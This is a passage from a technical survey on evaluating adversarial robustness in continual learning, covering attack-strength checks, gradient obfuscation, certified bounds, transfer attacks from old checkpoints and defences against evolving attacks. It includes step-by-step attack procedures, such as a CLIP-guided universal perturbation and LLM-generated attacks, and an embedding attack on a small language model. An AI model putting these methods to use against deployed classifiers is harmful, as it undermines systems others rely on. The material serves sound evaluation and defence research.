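DGP's advantage is much smaller on photographs. On Split-CIFAR100, DGP scored 36.6% under AutoAttack and GPM scored 34.4%, with backward transfer of −12 and −13 respectively. These results are for the reduced limit of $\epsilon=2/255$, so they support only the conclusion that DGP slows the loss of robustness against very small changes when the model knows which task an image comes from.

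### A test on text

*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* applies the same two-matrix approach to a language model. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on six tasks in sequence, with 2,000 training examples and 200 test examples per task. Four are classification tasks scored by accuracy. The other two involve writing a summary or a headline and are scored by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference text.

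Text has no pixels to adjust, so four of the five attacks changed the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word or part of a word inside the model. The fifth changed the text itself by swapping in synonyms and adding typing errors, in 10% of the words for classification and 5% for writing. Averages over three seeds were:

| Method | Clean score | Clean backward transfer | Score under attack | Backward transfer under attack |
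|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection against forgetting | 55.21 | −2.11 | 37.47 | −7.52 |
| Replay | 55.61 | −0.07 | 40.85 | −1.81 |
| AdvCL, the paper's method | 56.64 | 0.38 | 44.22 | −0.40 |

AdvCL trains on slightly altered embeddings, some of which it shifts towards the average representation of the previous task. It scores 1.4 points higher than no protection on clean text, which may be noise with so few test examples, but almost seven points higher under attack. As with the photographs, most of the difference between methods appears only under attack.

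The attacked scores average over five attacks, one of which is random noise, so they are not worst-case results. An attacker would use whichever attack worked best on each text. Four of the attacks change the embeddings in ways a user could not type. When the researchers converted embeddings altered by a one-step attack back to the nearest words, every word was the same as before. These four attacks therefore measure how sensitive the model is to changes in its embeddings, and only the fifth, which rewrites the text, resembles what someone could do to a deployed system.

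## Checking that the attack was strong enough

True robust accuracy is the share of test images that no allowed change can push into the wrong class. Nobody can try every allowed change, so an evaluator runs an attack and counts the images on which it fails. Some of those images may have an adversarial version that the attack missed. The measured figure is therefore only an upper limit:

$$\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{measured robust accuracy}$$

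A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. In continual learning, it can also distort comparisons between checkpoints. If an attack works well on the model after task 1 but badly on the model after task 5, the robust matrix will understate forgetting.

An attack can only overestimate a model's robustness, so results from several attacks are easy to combine. AutoAttack does this by counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it.

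### Gradients that mislead the attacker

Gradient obfuscation means that the gradient gives an attack such as PGD little useful direction even though adversarial examples exist. Suppose an engineer makes a classifier round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of four before processing the image. Tiny changes to a pixel almost never change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD fails. The model seems to keep all its accuracy under attack, but an attacker who computes the gradient as if the rounding weren't there can still make it misclassify images.

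In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of nine defences from one leading conference relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of those completely and one partly. Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, even though the defences' developers had already tried adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues advise evaluators to design an attack for each defence and to treat standard packages such as AutoAttack as a starting point.

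Mi and colleagues argue that small replay buffers cause a form of gradient obfuscation specific to continual learning. The model overfits to the few old images it stores, which biases the gradients used to attack images during training. As evidence, they compared the gradients of an adversarially trained continual learner with those of a model trained on all the data together. On Split-CIFAR10, the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way, was at most about 0.4, and it was higher with 5,120 stored images than with 200.

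This shows that small buffers change the gradients, but not that the gradients fail to guide an attack. Two models can have different gradients that are both useful to an attacker. A more direct test would compare PGD with a black-box attack, separately for old and new tasks. If biased gradients were protecting the old classes, the black-box attack would do better than PGD on them.

The results of their remedy, storing only images that are hard to attack, also give weak support. In their *Supplementary Materials*, robust accuracy was 15.50% with this selection alone and 15.72% without it. The selection raised robust accuracy by 1.2 points when combined with corrected scores, but the standard deviations were nearly two points.

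### The standard checks

Most checks compare two attacks, or two strengths of one attack, where the evaluator knows which should do more damage:

| Check | Expected result | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| More steps and restarts | Accuracy falls, then levels off | Accuracy is still falling at the chosen setting |
| Larger $\epsilon$ | Accuracy falls smoothly to zero | Accuracy levels off above zero |
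| PGD against FGSM, same $\epsilon$ | PGD leaves less accuracy | The single step leaves less |
| White-box against black-box, same $\epsilon$ | White-box leaves less accuracy | Transfer or query attacks leave less |
| Same attack on an undefended model | Accuracy near zero at the usual limit | The undefended model keeps much of its accuracy |

The second check is to run the attack with an $\epsilon$ so large that the highest possible robust accuracy is known. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon=0.5$, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The model gives all these grey images one label, so with ten equally common classes its true robust accuracy is at most 10%. At $\epsilon=1$, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so true robust accuracy is zero unless the model gives every image the same label. A measured accuracy of 30% at either value of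 $\epsilon$ would prove that the attack is failing.

*SHIELD* shows why these checks are needed. These are some of its published accuracies, in percent. HNET is a similar method without the defence, and GEM's results come from Ru and colleagues:

| Model and benchmark | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SHIELD*, Split-CIFAR100 | 67.45 | 46.48 | 62.39 | 63.08 |
| *SHIELD*, Permuted MNIST | 97.96 | 79.09 | 97.44 | 80.08 |
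| GEM, Permuted MNIST | 96.4 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 12.1 |
| HNET, Permuted MNIST, class-incremental | 93.97 | 12.02 | 89.16 | 3.96 |

In all four rows, one step of FGSM leaves less accuracy than 100 steps of PGD. Unequal limits may be part of the reason. In a separate test on TinyImageNet, *SHIELD* used a limit of 4/255 for FGSM but 2/255 for PGD and AutoAttack. For the benchmarks in the table, it followed the settings of Ru and colleagues, whose PGD limit on Split-CIFAR100 is apparently 4/255. If FGSM had the same limit there, *SHIELD*'s robust accuracy at that limit is at most 46.48%, and the PGD figure is 16 points too high.

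The step size may also have weakened PGD. On TinyImageNet it was 4/255, twice the perturbation limit. A step that long takes each pixel value from anywhere in the allowed range to one end of it, so the attack can't make fine adjustments. It is unclear whether the other benchmarks had the same problem, but oversized steps would explain why 100 of them achieved so little.

*SHIELD* tested the attack with up to 200 steps. Accuracy fell over the first 10 to 25 steps and then stayed level. Accuracy would also level off if the attack were stuck, so this doesn't show that the attack was strong enough. *SHIELD* also raised the FGSM limit, but only to twice the value used in training. On Split-CIFAR100, the doubled limit is about 2.6/255, which is far too small to show whether accuracy reaches zero.

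On TinyImageNet, the undefended model, HNET, kept 46.37% of its 63.83% clean accuracy under AutoAttack, and *SHIELD* kept 51.78%. Either the attack was weak or the perturbation limit was too small to separate a defended model from an undefended one.

### Attack the classifier that makes the prediction

An attack can pass all these checks and still target the wrong part of a model. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues, 2026) studied a model on which ordinary gradient attacks work poorly. Fuzzy ARTMAP is a neural network design from 1992 that learns from each example once and stores no old examples. It builds thousands of small categories, each with one class label, and predicts the label of the highest-scoring category. Because it selects a single winner, an attacker gets almost no gradient.

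Their attack replaces the hard choice with a soft one. If $T_j$ is the score of category $j$ and $C_c$ is the set of categories labelled $c$, the probability of class $c$ is

$$P(c)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{j\in C_c}e^{T_j/\tau},$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{T_j/\tau}$ over all categories, so that the probabilities add up to 1. PGD then raises $-\log P(y)$ for the correct class $y$. The model itself stays unchanged, and only the attacker's loss is smooth. The temperature $\tau$ controls how closely the soft choice follows the hard one, and a poor value weakens the attack badly. On USPS, a set of handwritten digits, the attack succeeded on 93.8% of images with $\tau=0.01$ but only 54.1% with $\tau=0.10$, at $\epsilon=0.20$.

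The matched attack was the strongest on all four datasets. These are success rates in percent against undefended models, at $\epsilon=0.35$ on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Attack | USPS | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | EMNIST-Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with the matched loss | 100 | 89 | 100 | 96 |
| Transfer from a convolutional network | 97 | 18 | 41 | 12 |
| Square Attack | 64 | 28 | 61 | 80 |

An evaluator who used only the transfer attack on handwritten letters would conclude that the model resists 88% of attacks, when it resists at most 4%.

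The choice of attack also changed the ranking of defences. One defence trained the model on images altered in advance to fool an earlier version of it. On Fashion-MNIST, this defence averaged 82.1% accuracy under the transfer attack over limits from 0.05 to 0.35, the best of the defences Cairns and colleagues highlighted. Under the matched attack it averaged 14.9%, below the 24.4% of a model with no defence. These averages cover only images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

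Cairns and colleagues also ran four checks adapted from Athalye and colleagues, and all passed. But they ran them only on undefended models, and a defence is the most likely source of obfuscation. Their results for defended models do pass one of the checks, because the matched attack lowers accuracy more than the transfer attack does. The study covers small greyscale images and one unusual type of model, so we can infer little about deep networks from its percentages, but the principle applies to several common continual learning methods.

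Besides restricting the attack to the named task's outputs when there is a task label, an evaluator may have to replace the outputs altogether. iCaRL has ordinary class outputs, which it uses in training, but its predictions come from the nearest class average. An attack on the ordinary outputs is therefore an attack on a classifier that makes no predictions. The evaluator can instead give PGD these scores:

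$$s_c(x)=-\lVert\varphi(x)-\mu_c\rVert^2$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ is the network's internal representation of the image and $\mu_c$ is the stored average for class $c$. The scores are smooth, so PGD can use them directly.

When a network adds a feature extractor for each task, the attack needs gradients through all the extractors that contribute to the prediction, including frozen ones. Freezing an extractor keeps its weights fixed during training, but its output still depends on the pixels the attacker changes. Some code switches off gradients for frozen parts to save memory, which would leave those parts out of the attack's gradient without any error message.

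Methods that select from stored prompts make a discrete choice, as Fuzzy ARTMAP does. An attack that keeps the original prompt fixed misses input changes that would make the model select the wrong one. The evaluator should let the model select again after each attack step, and also try a soft version of the selection that weights the prompts.

*SHIELD* makes a similar choice in the class-incremental setting. It generates one network per task, runs the image through all of them and uses the most confident output, the one with the lowest entropy. An attack can succeed by changing the predicted class within the correct task or by making another task's network more confident. PGD can do the latter by raising the entropy of the correct task's network while lowering that of another. *SHIELD* chooses the task from the altered image, as it should, but its supplement describes no attack aimed at that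 choice. Its 15.17% accuracy under AutoAttack on class-incremental Split-CIFAR100 is therefore a loose upper bound on its robustness. FGSM already reduced accuracy to 9.8%, though perhaps with a larger perturbation limit.

### Searching for attacks automatically

Designing an attack for every method takes expert time. In *Automatic Attack Discovery for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning via Large Language Models*, Kang, Wu and Wang (2025) used a language model to design the attacks instead. Their system, ACraft, targets few-shot class-incremental learning, where each new class comes with only a handful of training images. It attacks the training data rather than the test images, but the search method could be used for either.

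ACraft works in a loop. The language model writes several attacks as code, and an evaluator runs each one and scores it by the damage to old and new classes, minus a penalty for cost. A reinforcement learning controller then decides whether the language model should write a new attack, refine an old one or combine several. With GPT-4o mini, a single prompt without feedback lowered accuracy by 19.1 points on average, while the full loop lowered it by 53.7. A search took 47 minutes.

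The size of ACraft's advantage is uncertain. On miniImageNet, the attack lowered average accuracy from 62.78% to 23.10% according to the paper's text, but to 17.13% according to its results table. The table also lists a drop of 58.89 points, which matches neither figure. Older attacks, FGSM and PGD, lowered average accuracy by less than five points, but the comparison may be uneven because the score weighs damage against the size of the change, whereas a standard test sets a fixed limit on that size.

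Kang and colleagues also show why an evaluator should report results for old and new classes separately. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, the standard attacks had almost no effect on the classes learned first, and two of them also failed on the new classes. ACraft lowered accuracy by about 70% on the old classes and 45% on the new ones. An overall average could make a standard attack look moderately effective even if it had almost no effect on most of the classes the model had learned.

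For attacks on test images, evaluators should also check the attack's strength separately for each task. They can run PGD with more steps and compare it with Square Attack on that task's images. Extra steps may still strengthen an attack on airplanes after they have stopped helping on ships and trucks.

### Diagnosing a strange result

AutoAttack should normally leave less accuracy than a plain 20-step PGD attack. In the results of Mi and colleagues for replay with adversarial training on Split-CIFAR100, with 2,000 stored images, it does so in only one setting:

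| Setting | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | 18.77 | 7.20 | 7.01 |
| Task-incremental | 62.01 | 21.16 | 24.04 |

The task-incremental gap between PGD and AutoAttack is 2.9 points, and the standard deviations over three seeds are 0.38 for PGD and 0.23 for AutoAttack, so chance is unlikely to explain it. In the Split-CIFAR100 results, accuracy is also higher under AutoAttack than under PGD with task labels and lower without them, for all seven methods and both buffer sizes.

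Gradient obfuscation can't easily explain this gap. It would weaken PGD more than AutoAttack, which includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, so the gap should go the other way. A smaller perturbation limit or a different set of test images for AutoAttack could produce the gap, but only if the difference applied to just one of the two settings.

An attack aimed at the wrong outputs fits the pattern better. If AutoAttack worked on all 100 outputs, it could stop once the model predicted a class from another task, even though scoring uses the task label to exclude such classes. This problem doesn't arise in the class-incremental setting, where the attack should target all 100 outputs.

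However, the simplest version of this explanation doesn't fit the published results. AutoAttack's public code leaves alone any image that the model already gets wrong. If both settings used the same trained models, at least $62.01-18.77=43.2\%$ of images are classified correctly with the task label but wrongly among all 100 classes. AutoAttack would have returned these images unaltered, so the task-incremental score would be at least 43.2%, but the published score is 24.04%. The mistake is therefore possible only if the code was modified or if the attacked and scored outputs were only partly mismatched.

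Another possible cause is that the code applied the task label by setting the other 90 outputs to a huge negative number, which can distort losses that compare several scores. This should do the most harm when a task has only two classes, as in Split-CIFAR10, but the same method shows gaps of less than 0.4 points there, so this is probably not the main cause either.

The *Supplementary Materials* don't state which outputs AutoAttack used, so the cause remains unknown and all of these explanations are inferences. To find out, someone could run both attacks on the ten outputs of the named task and count an image as robust only if both fail. Until then, the lower figure, 21.16%, is the safer upper limit.

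The *Supplementary Materials* contain a clearer case of a weak attack. Mi and colleagues tested their full method with an "adaptive" AutoAttack, which included the score correction that the method uses in training. On class-incremental Split-CIFAR10 with 200 stored images, accuracy was 43.34% on clean images, 41.76% under the adaptive attack and 18.35% under the ordinary version. The adaptive attack therefore lowered accuracy by only 1.58 percentage points.

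Mi and colleagues suggest that the attack overfitted to the correction. Another possible explanation is that AutoAttack skips images the model already gets wrong. The correction lowers the scores of old classes, so the corrected model probably gets most old images wrong. AutoAttack would then return these images unaltered, and the real classifier, which apparently doesn't use the correction at test time, would get many of them right. Adaptive PGD, which doesn't have to skip images, left 23.99% accuracy. If an adaptive attack leaves more accuracy than the ordinary one, it has failed as a test and the ordinary result should be used.

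They also ran RayS, a black-box attack that uses only the predicted label and is limited to 10,000 queries. For replay with TRADES and 200 stored images, the "defense success rate" under RayS was 7.55%, while class-incremental accuracy under AutoAttack was 15.53%. RayS gave the lower figure in four of eight such comparisons. The *Supplementary Materials* don't specify whether the rate means robust accuracy at the same perturbation limit. If it does, this baseline fails the black-box check and is at most half as robust as the main results suggest.

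### What certified bounds add

Attacks can only lower the upper limit on robust accuracy. A certified bound works from the other side, by proving that no allowed change can alter the prediction for a given image. The share of images that are both correct and certified is a lower limit:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}$$

*SHIELD* uses interval bound propagation, which follows a whole range of inputs through the network. Each pixel value becomes an interval with a midpoint $\mu$ and a radius $r$, where $r$ starts at $\epsilon$. A layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ turns these into

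$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r .$$

The absolute values account for the worst combination of changes for each output. Each end of the interval then passes through an activation function such as ReLU. At the last layer, the image is certified if the lowest possible score of the correct class is higher than the highest possible score of every other class.

Suppose a model has two inputs, $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=0.2$, and two class scores, $z_1=2x_1-x_2$ and $z_2=x_1-x_2$. If each input can change by up to $\epsilon=0.1$, $z_1$ lies between 0.7 and 1.3, and $z_2$ lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The intervals don't overlap, so class 1 is certified. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the intervals are 0.4 to 1.6 and 0 to 0.8. The certificate fails because they overlap, but no attack can succeed because $z_1-z_2=x_1$, which is at least 0.4. The method assumes that the two scores can reach their worst values independently.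 The resulting errors build up over many layers, so a failed certificate doesn't show that an image is vulnerable.

*SHIELD* trains the network to keep the intervals narrow by adding a loss on the worst-case scores to the ordinary loss. It also blends pairs of training images, using a smaller radius for more even blends. With both techniques, it reached 63.08% accuracy under AutoAttack on Split-CIFAR100, compared with 36.6% for DGP. But a version without the worst-case loss reached 56.58%, so about three quarters of that lead came from other parts of the method or from how the methods were compared.

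*SHIELD* plots certified accuracy against $\epsilon$ only for Permuted MNIST, so there is no certified lower limit for photographs to compare with the attack results. It also reports the share of certified images that kept their guarantee after the final task, which averaged 97.7% on Permuted MNIST and 99.0% on Split-CIFAR100. This share doesn't measure how many images were certified in the first place. If only a fifth of the test images were certified at first, and 99% of those kept their guarantee, just under 20% of the test set would still be certified.

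Those percentages assume that a certificate still holds if its margin, the gap between the two worst-case scores, is more than twice the largest change in any class score. The factor of two is needed because the correct class's score could fall by that amount while a rival's rises by the same amount. For this test, *SHIELD* defines the change on the unaltered image, but the guarantee has to cover every altered version too. Recomputing the intervals with the final weights would test this more directly and take only about two forward passes per image.

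A certificate also covers only the classifier and the type of change it was calculated for. *SHIELD*'s intervals apply to the network for one task, so they assume that the image's task is known. In the class-incremental setting, an attacker might leave that network's prediction unchanged and still cause a misclassification by making another task's network more confident. A certificate for this setting would also need bounds on the entropy of every task's network.

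## Testing old attacks on new versions, and new attacks over time

In the robust matrix, the attacker computes each perturbation on the checkpoint under attack, using an attack the evaluator chose in advance. A real attacker may have only an older version of the model, and someone may invent a new kind of attack after the model is in use. These two situations need separate tests.

### Attacking the current model from an old checkpoint

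*Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024) considers an attacker who steals one version of an ordinary classifier and, after the owner replaces it, uses the stolen weights to craft images that fool the replacement. The owner can train a replacement that reacts differently to such images. This is harder with a continual learner, because its next version should behave like the last one on old tasks.

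Kim and Lee tested such attacks on four class-incremental methods. On Split-CIFAR100, the procedure was:

1. Train the model on all ten tasks and save a checkpoint after each.
2. Choose a checkpoint $a$ and collect the test images of every class it has learned.
3. Compute a perturbation for each image on checkpoint $a$.
4. Give the altered images to the final checkpoint $T$.
5. Take the images that checkpoint $T$ classified correctly before the change, and calculate the share that it now misclassifies.

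This share is the attack success rate:

$$\text{ASR}_a=\frac{\big|\{(x,y)\in C_a:\ f_T(x'_a)\neq y\}\big|}{|C_a|}$$

Here $C_a$ is the set of unaltered test images from tasks 1 to $a$ that checkpoint $T$ classifies correctly, and $x'_a$ is the image altered using checkpoint $a$. $f_T$ gives checkpoint $T$'s prediction, and vertical bars denote the number of images. If $a=T$, the formula describes an ordinary direct attack.

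These are PGD's success rates, in percent. ER-ACE and ER-AML are replay methods whose losses reduce sudden changes in how the network represents old classes.

| Method | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 5 | Checkpoint 9 | Final checkpoint (direct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 70.2 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 89.1 |
| GDumb | 70.6 | 71.7 | 98.0 | 94.4 |
| ER-ACE | 84.0 | 80.3 | 79.6 | 82.1 |
| ER-AML | 73.6 | 71.9 | 73.7 | 78.3 |

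An attacker with a checkpoint nine tasks old can therefore make the final model misclassify at least 70% of the first-task images it would otherwise get right. Kim and Lee also conclude that newer checkpoints produce better attacks. The iCaRL results fit this well, but the ER-ACE and ER-AML results barely change with checkpoint age.

### Separating old attacks from old classes

The first column in this table covers only images from the ten oldest classes, while the last covers all 100 classes. Older classes may be easier to attack, as Khan and colleagues found with digits, so the table confounds the age of the attack with the age of the classes. This could explain why ER-ACE seems more vulnerable to attacks made on its first checkpoint than to a direct attack.

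An invented example with three tasks shows how misleading the averages can be. The numbers are success rates against the final checkpoint, in percent, assuming that it classifies equally many clean images correctly in each task:

| Attack computed on | Task 1 images | Task 2 images | Task 3 images | Average, as in Kim and Lee's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 60 | | | 60 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 70 | 50 | | 60 |
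| Checkpoint 3 (direct) | 90 | 80 | 40 | 70 |

The oldest attack is almost as good as the direct one on average, but it is 30 points worse on the task 1 images alone. Each column shows the effect of the attack's age on a fixed set of images, and each row shows the effect of the classes' age.

An evaluator should publish the whole table and the number of images used for each cell, because the final model may classify only a few of the oldest images correctly.

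Class age doesn't fully explain GDumb's results. FGSM transferred from checkpoint 9 succeeded on 97.2% of images from the first 90 classes, but FGSM run directly on the final model succeeded on only 80.2% of images from all 100. If GDumb is about equally accurate on every task, the first 90 classes supply nine tenths of the images in the direct test. A 97.2% success rate on those images would then give at least 87.5% overall, even if the attack failed on all the others. The direct attack was therefore probably weaker than the transferred one on the same images, which suggests misleading gradients in the final model or an error in the figures.

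This test takes little extra computation because an evaluator who has filled the robust matrix can save the altered images and run them through every later checkpoint. The evaluator has to attack all the images, including those the older checkpoint gets wrong, and save the result even when the attack fails. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) found that a new model can misclassify adversarial examples that failed against the old one, even if the new model is more robust on average.

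### Why old attacks still work

Attacks also transfer between models with no common history. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* that the decision boundaries of different models lie close together, whichever direction one measures in. A perturbation that pushes an image well past one model's boundary will therefore often push it past another's.

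One of the two reasons Kim and Lee give for why continual learners should be especially vulnerable is the similarity between checkpoints. Checkpoints closer to the final one had weights and internal representations more similar to it, and attacks from them transferred better.

The other reason is that the model grows more complex. Attack success depends on the direction of transfer, even though the similarity between two checkpoints is the same both ways. With iCaRL on Split-MNIST, PGD attacks made on checkpoint 4 succeeded on 94.1% of images against checkpoint 5, while attacks made on checkpoint 5 succeeded on 84.3% against checkpoint 4. Kim and Lee measured how steeply the loss changes with the pixels and how sharply it curves with the last layer's weights. Both increased as the model learned more classes, so the same perturbation should do more damage to a later checkpoint.

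The evidence for these explanations is limited because it all comes from digits. For the three methods other than iCaRL, even direct attacks on digits succeeded on less than 19% of images at $\epsilon=0.3$. The single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues did far more damage to a digit classifier at a smaller $\epsilon$. The attacks on these three methods may have been weak, or the pixel values may have been on a different scale.

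The difference between the two directions may also have a simpler cause. Checkpoint 5 has been trained on two more digits than checkpoint 4. An attack on checkpoint 5 might push a "4" towards "9", which checkpoint 4 cannot output. Restricting the attack to the eight digits that both checkpoints were trained on would show whether this matters.

GDumb's results on photographs suggest that inherited weights aren't essential for old attacks to work on new versions. GDumb trains a new network from scratch for each checkpoint, yet attacks from its first checkpoint succeed about as often as iCaRL's. The final models may also be so fragile that many small changes cause errors. Kim and Lee don't report results for random noise of the same size, which would be a useful control.

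### Why AutoAttack is a poor measure of transfer

AutoAttack is the strongest of the three attacks when it targets the final model directly, but usually the weakest when it starts from an old checkpoint. These are success rates on Split-CIFAR100, in percent:

| Method | PGD from checkpoint 1 | AutoAttack from checkpoint 1 | PGD, direct | AutoAttack, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 70.2 | 64.8 | 89.1 | 92.8 |
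| GDumb | 70.6 | 11.0 | 94.4 | 96.8 |
| ER-ACE | 84.0 | 44.3 | 82.1 | 86.2 |
| ER-AML | 73.6 | 27.3 | 78.3 | 83.5 |

AutoAttack tests whether an adversarial version of an image exists for one particular model. It keeps the first version that works, which may be only just across that model's decision boundary. One of its components, FAB, looks for the smallest change that works. Croce and Hein left FAB out of their tests of randomized classifiers because its results lie so close to the boundary that a slight variation in the classifier can undo them. Training on another task also changes the classifier, so it may undo adversarial images found earlier.

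AutoAttack also returns an image unchanged if the old checkpoint already misclassifies it or if all the component attacks fail. The final checkpoint then receives a clean image, and the test counts this as a failed transfer.

A better transfer attack runs PGD for all its steps and keeps the image with the highest loss. Kim and Lee's PGD used ten steps, each a tenth of the limit, so a pixel value could reach the limit only if every step moved it in the same direction. Larger steps might make the attack transfer better. An attacker who has several old checkpoints could also attack them all at once. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a similar use of several models to make targeted attacks transfer.

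Adversarial training makes these attacks less successful but doesn't stop them. Kim and Lee tested models trained with TABA, FLAIR and FLAIR+ on Split-CIFAR100, and FGSM from checkpoint 9 still succeeded on nearly half of the images, compared with 73% to 97% for the undefended methods.

### Targeted attacks that fade after updates

*Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning* seems to contradict these results, since it reports that adversarial examples often stop working after the model is updated. The attacker has only the first checkpoint, which can recognize ten of the 100 classes, but also knows the names of the classes that will be added later. The attacker wants a single pattern of pixel changes that makes every later version classify any image as one chosen class, such as "skyscraper".

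Ordinary gradient attacks do this badly. MIFGSM, which repeats the FGSM step and adds momentum, reached the chosen class on 21.64% of CIFAR-100 images, averaged over nine learning methods and ten checkpoints. The paper's own attack, SAE, lasts longer because it also uses CLIP, a public model that matches images with text. It works like this:

1. Collect public photos of other classes and discard any that resemble the target class.
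2. Add the same pattern to all the remaining photos, and vary them with random rotations, shifts and changes of scale.
3. Adjust the pattern so that CLIP's representation of the photos moves towards the name of the target class and away from the other class names.
4. At the same time, use the first checkpoint's gradients to make the pattern work on the classifier itself.
5. Keep the pattern within the limit, and repeat.

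CLIP's representation of a skyscraper doesn't depend on the first checkpoint, so later training should affect the pattern less. On CIFAR-100, SAE succeeded 50.07% of the time on average, compared with 32.49% for the best earlier attack. On ImageNet-100, the figures were 29.71% and 20.84%. The paper's headline improvement of 31.28 points is larger because it compares SAE with the average of six earlier attacks, several of which almost never worked.

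These averages include the first checkpoint, whose weights the attacker has. Excluding it lowers SAE's average from about 39.9% to 35.45%, apparently across both datasets. Success also varied widely by target class, averaging 87.20% for "bicycle" but only 18.22% for "cloud" across five learning methods. According to the paper's text, every target class averaged above 50%, but five of the ten in the results table are below that.

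SAE's usual perturbation limit is 32/255, four times the limit in Kim and Lee's test. With "skyscraper" as the target, halving the limit reduced the attack's success rate from 77.37% to 54.15%. For iCaRL, adversarial training reduced the success rate from 70.97% to 41.26%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 75.28% to 61.57%.

### Reconciling the two findings

The two groups measured success in very different ways:

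| | Untargeted test (Kim and Lee) | Targeted test (SAE) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | Any wrong class | One chosen class |
| Perturbation | Separate for each image | The same for all images |
| Attacker's checkpoint | Any earlier one | Only the first |
| Limit | 8/255 | 32/255 |
| iCaRL on CIFAR-100, simple gradient attack | 70.2% from checkpoint 1 to the final one | 17.94% on average over ten checkpoints |

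Suppose a targeted attack alters a photo of a bicycle so that the first checkpoint classifies it as a skyscraper, but after an update the model classifies it as a train. The targeted attack has failed on the updated model, but the same result would be a success for an untargeted attack, which only needs a wrong label. This agrees with *Adversarial Examples*, which reports that untargeted examples transfer much better than targeted ones. The SAE experiments leave out untargeted attacks because, according to the paper, a large enough perturbation can mislead these models anyway.

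The type of perturbation probably matters too, since a pattern that has to work on every image can't be tailored to any particular one. The two studies differ in both the attack's goal and the type of perturbation, so comparing them doesn't show how much each contributes. An evaluator could measure this by testing targeted and untargeted attacks, each with per-image and shared perturbations, on the same checkpoints with the same perturbation limit. On present evidence, an attacker with only an old checkpoint can cause many errors in a newer version, but can cause a chosen error much less reliably.

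### New attacks on the same classes

In the second kind of test, the classes stay fixed and the attacks change. For example, an engineer might train a CIFAR-10 classifier to resist small changes in pixel values before someone publishes an attack that distorts the shapes in the image. The engineer then has to update the model without losing its resistance to the first attack. *Position* (2024) calls this goal continual adaptive robustness. Zhou and Hua compare the problem to domain-incremental learning because the labels stay the same while the inputs change.

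The usual protocol is:

1. Choose the attacks, their limits and their order.
2. Train the model to resist the first attack and save it.
3. When a new attack arrives, fine-tune the model on it and save the new version. State how many examples of the attack the defender gets and whether the defender can use earlier attacks again.
4. Test every version on clean images and on all the attacks so far, and ideally on some that it has not met yet.

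The results form a matrix like the one for tasks, but with a column for each attack. Let $x'_k$ be an image altered by attack $k$, and let $h$ be the classifier. Two metrics summarize a row with $K$ attacks:

$$\text{Average}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Pr[h(x'_k)=y],\qquad \text{Union}=\Pr[h(x'_k)=y\text{ for every }k]$$

If one attack fools the model on half the images and another fools it on the other half, average accuracy is 50% and union accuracy is zero. Union accuracy is a better measure of security, because an attacker can choose the attack that works best on each image.

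### Keeping old defences while adding new ones

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) started with a CIFAR-10 model that resists changes of limited Euclidean length. They then introduced an attack that distorts shapes, one that limits the largest pixel change, and one that shifts colours. Training on the second attack alone reduced accuracy under the first from 69.7% to 45.45%. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) and *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) also report that training on new attacks weakens earlier defences.

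The remedy of Dai and colleagues is a penalty on how far an attack can move the model's class scores:

$$R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{x'\in C(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2$$

Here $h$ gives the class scores, $m$ is the number of training images and $C(x_i)$ contains the versions of image $x_i$ that the attack allows. They proved that if neither of two attacks can move the scores far, the model's losses under the two attacks can't differ much, apart from a sampling error. With the penalty, accuracy under the first attack fell only from 69.84% to 62.22%. After all four attacks, the results in percent were:

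| Fine-tuning on | Penalty | Average accuracy | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | No | 42.26 | 2.49 |
| Newest attack only | Yes | 46.01 | 19.20 |
| Mix of all known attacks | No | 54.41 | 29.44 |
| Mix of all known attacks | Yes | 58.85 | 34.92 |
| Worst known attack for each image | No | 57.71 | 36.02 |

The average isn't enough. The model in the first row had 42.26% average accuracy but only 3.93% accuracy under the attack that distorts shapes.

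The penalty clearly helps, but training without it on the worst attack for each image gave slightly higher union accuracy. The two best approaches took almost the same total time, 26.86 hours with the penalty and 26.75 without, because the penalty doubles the initial training time. The penalty's advantage is faster updates, as adding the last attack took 3.35 hours with the penalty and the mix of attacks, compared with 8.45 hours for training on the worst attack. Retraining from scratch on the worst of the four attacks took 61.09 hours and reached 37.44% union accuracy. On the other two datasets, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, retraining from scratch did better than the updates.

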